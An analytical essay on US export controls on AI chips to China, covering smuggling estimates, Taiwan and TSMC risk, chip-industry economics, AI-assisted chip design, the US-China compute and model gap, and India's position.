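Before 2022 the United States had mostly restricted chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei. The October 2022 rules covered every chip above certain performance thresholds. A seller needed a licence and was unlikely to get one, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below the thresholds, and a year later the Commerce Department changed the thresholds to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when Commerce required a licence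 for the H20 as well.

Washington then loosened its controls, lifting the H20 restrictions in July 2025. On 8 December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for sale there, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

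The new policy also raises money. Chips from Taiwan bound for China must first go to the United States for laboratory tests, and would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff on arrival there, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* questions whether the government can legally take proceeds from licensed chip sales, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

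In siliconcraft's terms, the United States had moved from denial towards dependence by selling China a good chip but not the best one. However, China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200 too, as Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

The reversal supports Kotasthane's doubt that America could sustain its controls, though it came during an AI boom, not the downturn he had in mind.

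Smugglers have supplied China with many of the chips that Nvidia could not legally sell there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. One starts with the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

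Two cases make up most of the known volume. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves how many chips reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Customs records also suggest diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

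Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, first admitted it publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the law but could not follow its chips through the supply chain, and blamed "our customers' customers' customer". He had found no proof against Megaspeed, but Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025 after getting the impression that it "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang had an obvious interest in describing the problem as one nobody could control, but his admission that Nvidia could not say where its chips were is still significant.

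Chinese developers can also rent computing power abroad without moving any chips. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called this a workaround and wanted it stopped. Yet Epoch notes that current rules generally permit it. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports.

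Kotasthane was right that the controls would be hard to police. But their supporters wanted a wide gap in computing power, not a complete block on chips reaching China, and by that standard the controls have worked. Epoch estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. These records may miss smuggled chips, but China would still be far behind if Epoch's estimate of those were added.

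### Would China control TSMC?

TSMC had 69.9 per cent of the world's foundry market in 2025, but Kotasthane doubts that China would gain control of the world's chips by taking Taiwan, since foreign supplies would stop and engineers could leave. The book quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying that an invader would find the plants unusable without constant collaboration with companies abroad. Liu had good reason to discourage an invasion, but the plants do depend on those companies.

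The argument covers only who would control the plants. If the plants stopped, everyone would lose their output, which would be a disaster whoever held the island. According to a 2022 report for the American semiconductor industry association, cited by Finviz, a blockade could cut American economic output by 11 per cent and China's by 16 per cent, a worse crisis than that of 2008. Kotasthane did expect a shock, but one that large makes it hard to call Taiwan's importance overstated.

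Because China would lose more, it also has a reason not to attack. RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* describes the concentration of chipmaking as a stabilising force in some ways, since no country can dominate the whole chain. Export controls weaken this restraint, because the fewer advanced chips China can get from TSMC, the less it loses if TSMC stops production. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* adds that if China became independent of Taiwan's fabs much sooner than the United States did, the United States would be more vulnerable than China. Huawei's output suggests that China is years away from that independence in AI chips.

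More fabs in friendly countries would reduce the danger, as the book recommends, but they have to exist before a crisis. Engineers who escaped from Taiwan would take their knowledge with them, but a new fab for them to work in would take years to build.

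## What the argument implies for AI computing power

Manchi and Kotasthane said little about AI itself, mostly in an episode of The Seen and the Unseen that Varma recorded in late November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Varma asked about a rumour that Altman had been raising money for a chip company to compete with Nvidia. Kotasthane replied that AI developers need chips that take in a lot of data and do many calculations in parallel, which a general-purpose Intel processor does badly. Nvidia had designed its graphics processors for video games, and they turned out to suit AI. He thought OpenAI might want to design its own chips to save money, since it knew better than Nvidia what its models needed.

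Google was already designing its own AI chips in 2023, and the practice has become common among the largest buyers. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it, so buyers still depend on Taiwan as much as before, even though competition among designers has made them less dependent on Nvidia.

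### How a divided industry could slow AI

Kotasthane's worst case was that politics would stall the industry, so that the chip needed for some distant "ChatGPT 20" might never arrive. He reasoned that when countries stop sharing the work, chips cost more to make and prices rise. Buyers then buy fewer chips, so chipmakers earn less. Because chipmakers fund research from their earnings, they do less of it, and the next generation of chips comes later or not at all.

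Manchi puts research spending at roughly 15 per cent of revenue. At that rate, a chip company with revenue of 100 spends 15 on research. If it loses buyers who account for 30 of that revenue, its research budget falls to 10.5. To keep spending 15, it would have to raise the share to about 21 per cent of its remaining revenue.

Higher prices do not always reduce revenue, however. If the price of a chip rises by 20 per cent and buyers take 10 per cent fewer, revenue rises by 8 per cent, although the higher cost of making the chips may cancel the gain. If Chinese buyers spend the missing 30 with Huawei, and Huawei also puts 15 per cent into research, the world's research budget is still 15. The loss comes from duplication, because Huawei has to spend much of its 4.5 on problems that Nvidia and TSMC have already solved. This is closer to Manchi's worst case, in which China and everyone else work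 separately.

The cost would also be unequal. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the office that ran the CHIPS Act subsidies, said in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that doing everything alone would be "inherently a losing hand" for China. He pointed out that even an Nvidia processor combines American technology with Korean memory and Taiwanese manufacturing.

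The mechanism mainly depends on whether anyone replaces the lost buyers. Nvidia lost most of its market share in China. Huang said it had about 95 per cent of the market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. By the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 per cent and Huawei had 28, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

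Other buyers more than made up for this. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nvidia reported in October 2025 that it had orders worth 500 billion dollars for its two newest generations of chips over 2025 and 2026, and by March 2026 Huang expected to sell at least 1 trillion dollars' worth through 2027. Demand still exceeds supply, although Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

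One episode tests the condition almost directly. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s and was waiting for Beijing to approve imports. It reportedly stopped production and used the capacity to make its next generation of chips for American customers. In terms of the example above, the company lost buyers worth 30 while others were waiting to spend at least as much, so it had no reason to cut research. The stalling mechanism is sound economics, but it has not operated in AI chips so far.

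Losing Chinese customers could still hurt chipmakers, because the new demand comes from very few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching 1 trillion dollars a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If those five companies cut their spending at the same time, chipmakers would badly need the sales they had lost in China.

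### The downturn that has not come

Kotasthane expected something like that to happen eventually. The chip industry goes through booms and slumps, and he thought that in the next slump American suppliers would tell their government that their only remaining buyers were Chinese. Countries would then give up on self-sufficiency and go back to some kind of normal trade with China. He did not expect globalisation to recover within two to four years.

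Kim also predicted a slump, and planned for a glut of chips partway through the CHIPS Act programme. But TechInsights, the research firm he later joined, forecast that the industry's revenue would reach 1 trillion dollars in 2026, three years earlier than expected, mainly because data centres were buying so much memory that its price soared.

When the United States reopened some sales to China, Chinese customers ordering H200s competed with American customers for scarce capacity. This was the opposite of the situation Kotasthane described, so his forecast is untested.

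The forecast also assumes that China would be glad to buy, but by the time of the reopening Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese chips. Huang said in March that Chinese regulators had approved some purchases, so sales are still possible. But a slump that made Nvidia desperate to sell would not by itself make the Chinese government want to depend on Nvidia again.

### AI that designs chips

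Manchi doubted that AI could soon design advanced chips. He said that companies keep their best designs secret and that the decade-old public material covered only simpler chips, so AI had no equivalent of Wikipedia to learn from. Kotasthane was slightly more hopeful and thought AI might design very basic chips within a couple of years. He said DARPA wanted software that could turn an architecture into a chip in 24 hours without human involvement.

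Varma asked whether a program could learn without human examples, as one had learned chess by playing against itself. Nvidia had already shown that this was possible for small circuits. In 2022 its researchers described a system that learned by trial and error to lay out circuits that add numbers, with a reward for making them small and fast. A computer can measure size and speed, so the system needed no library of good designs. Nvidia's H100 generation contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way.

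Secrecy is also less of an obstacle for the companies that hold the secrets. A few weeks before the podcast, Nvidia announced ChipNeMo, a language model that it had trained further on its own design documents and code. It answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for design software and summarised bug reports. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, and that Google would use the improved version in a coming AI chip. The very basic chips that Kotasthane expected had also already appeared. In 2023 researchers at New York University designed a small 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4 and sent it to be made on an old process.

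Engineers still set the goals and checked the results in all these cases. The examples end in 2025, and AI models have become much better at writing code since then, so AI now does at least this much in chip design. Manchi was right that the best design data is private, but he drew too strong a conclusion from it. That secrecy favors companies such as Nvidia and Google, which can train AI on their own past work, over newcomers with only public data. AI may therefore strengthen the existing chokepoints in design before it loosens any. It can do little about Huawei's main problems, which are in manufacturing.

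### Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. The gap between single sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives a much smaller gap, with 46 per cent of the world's computing capacity in the United States and 21 per cent in China. Li (2026) reported Wu's figures in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, for the state-run Global Times. The figures appear to cover computing of all kinds, which would explain part of the difference. Chinese data is also incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warned that an earlier set of Epoch figures for China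 was a lower bound because it counted only verified systems. But even by Wu's count, the United States has more than twice China's capacity.

The gap between the two countries' AI models is much narrower, and its size depends on who measures it and how:

| Source | Date | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek, on its own V4 model | spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
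| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent in performance |
| China Daily (state-run) | October 2026 | about 3 per cent in performance |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | possibly up to 9 months |

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own estimate comes from its technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council's article adds that the real gap may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their own research. The Bloomberg figure, from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), was down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The last two are from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

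The percentages and the months can both be right, because many benchmarks have a maximum score. The best models bunch together near the top, so the difference in points shrinks even if the Chinese models reach each level just as late as before. The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

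Critics can point out that China caught up while the controls were in force. DW puts China's earlier lag at up to five years and says the chip curbs led Chinese companies to build open models on "good enough" technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that developers already run popular models on Chinese chips and are beginning to train on them. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese suppliers now have more than half of China's AI chip market, though Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

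This shows that Chinese developers have used scarce chips well, but the scarcity may still have harmed them. A company that is behind can copy what worked for the leader, and it can train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Both take less computing power than getting there first, though American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Smuggled chips, about a third of China's total, also helped Chinese developers. Efficient methods also spread, so if Chinese researchers publish a way to train a model with half the chips, an American company with seven times as many chips can use it too.

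The effect on China's choice of chips may be hard to reverse. The Institute for Progress argued that selling China another Nvidia chip, the B30A, would barely slow the Chinese chip industry, because Huawei cannot meet demand anyway and Beijing would reserve some customers for Huawei. Sales would, however, ease China's shortage of computing power. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

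The controls have thus greatly reduced the number of chips in China but had a much smaller effect on the quality of its best models. Nobody knows how good those models would have been with unlimited chips. The shortage probably matters more as companies need chips to serve millions of users as well as to train models, since copying a leader's work can't make up for missing computing capacity.

### India and the countries in between

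Like most countries, India neither makes AI chips nor faces American controls as strict as China's, but its access to chips depends on decisions made in Washington. A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 would have limited India to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027 without special permission, but the next administration dropped it. By late 2025 the Indian government said it had gathered more than 38,000 AI processors for researchers and start-ups to rent cheaply. Even if each matched an H100, they would be about 0.2 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Private data centres in India have more, but they buy from the same foreign suppliers. The fab at Dholera will not end this dependence, because its processes are far too old for leading AI chips.

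India does have engineers. Kotasthane told Varma that almost all of the ten largest fabless companies have a design centre there, and he thought America's new fabs would need Indian workers because they could not easily hire Chinese ones.

AI chips show why the book calls this talent only an indirect lever. Most of the engineers in Bengaluru who work on these chips work for American companies, which own the designs. If the Indian government tried to stop the work in a dispute over chip sales, the companies could move it elsewhere and the engineers could follow. India's influence is slower and comes through business, because a company that relies on thousands of Indian engineers has a reason to lobby against cutting off chip sales to India. Better AI design tools could weaken that influence if they reduced the number of engineers companies need.

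Kotasthane hopes that Indian hardware will follow the same path as Indian software, which had plenty of talent for years before it had products of its own. An Indian company that owned a widely used AI chip would give the country more direct leverage, although the company would still need TSMC to make the chip.
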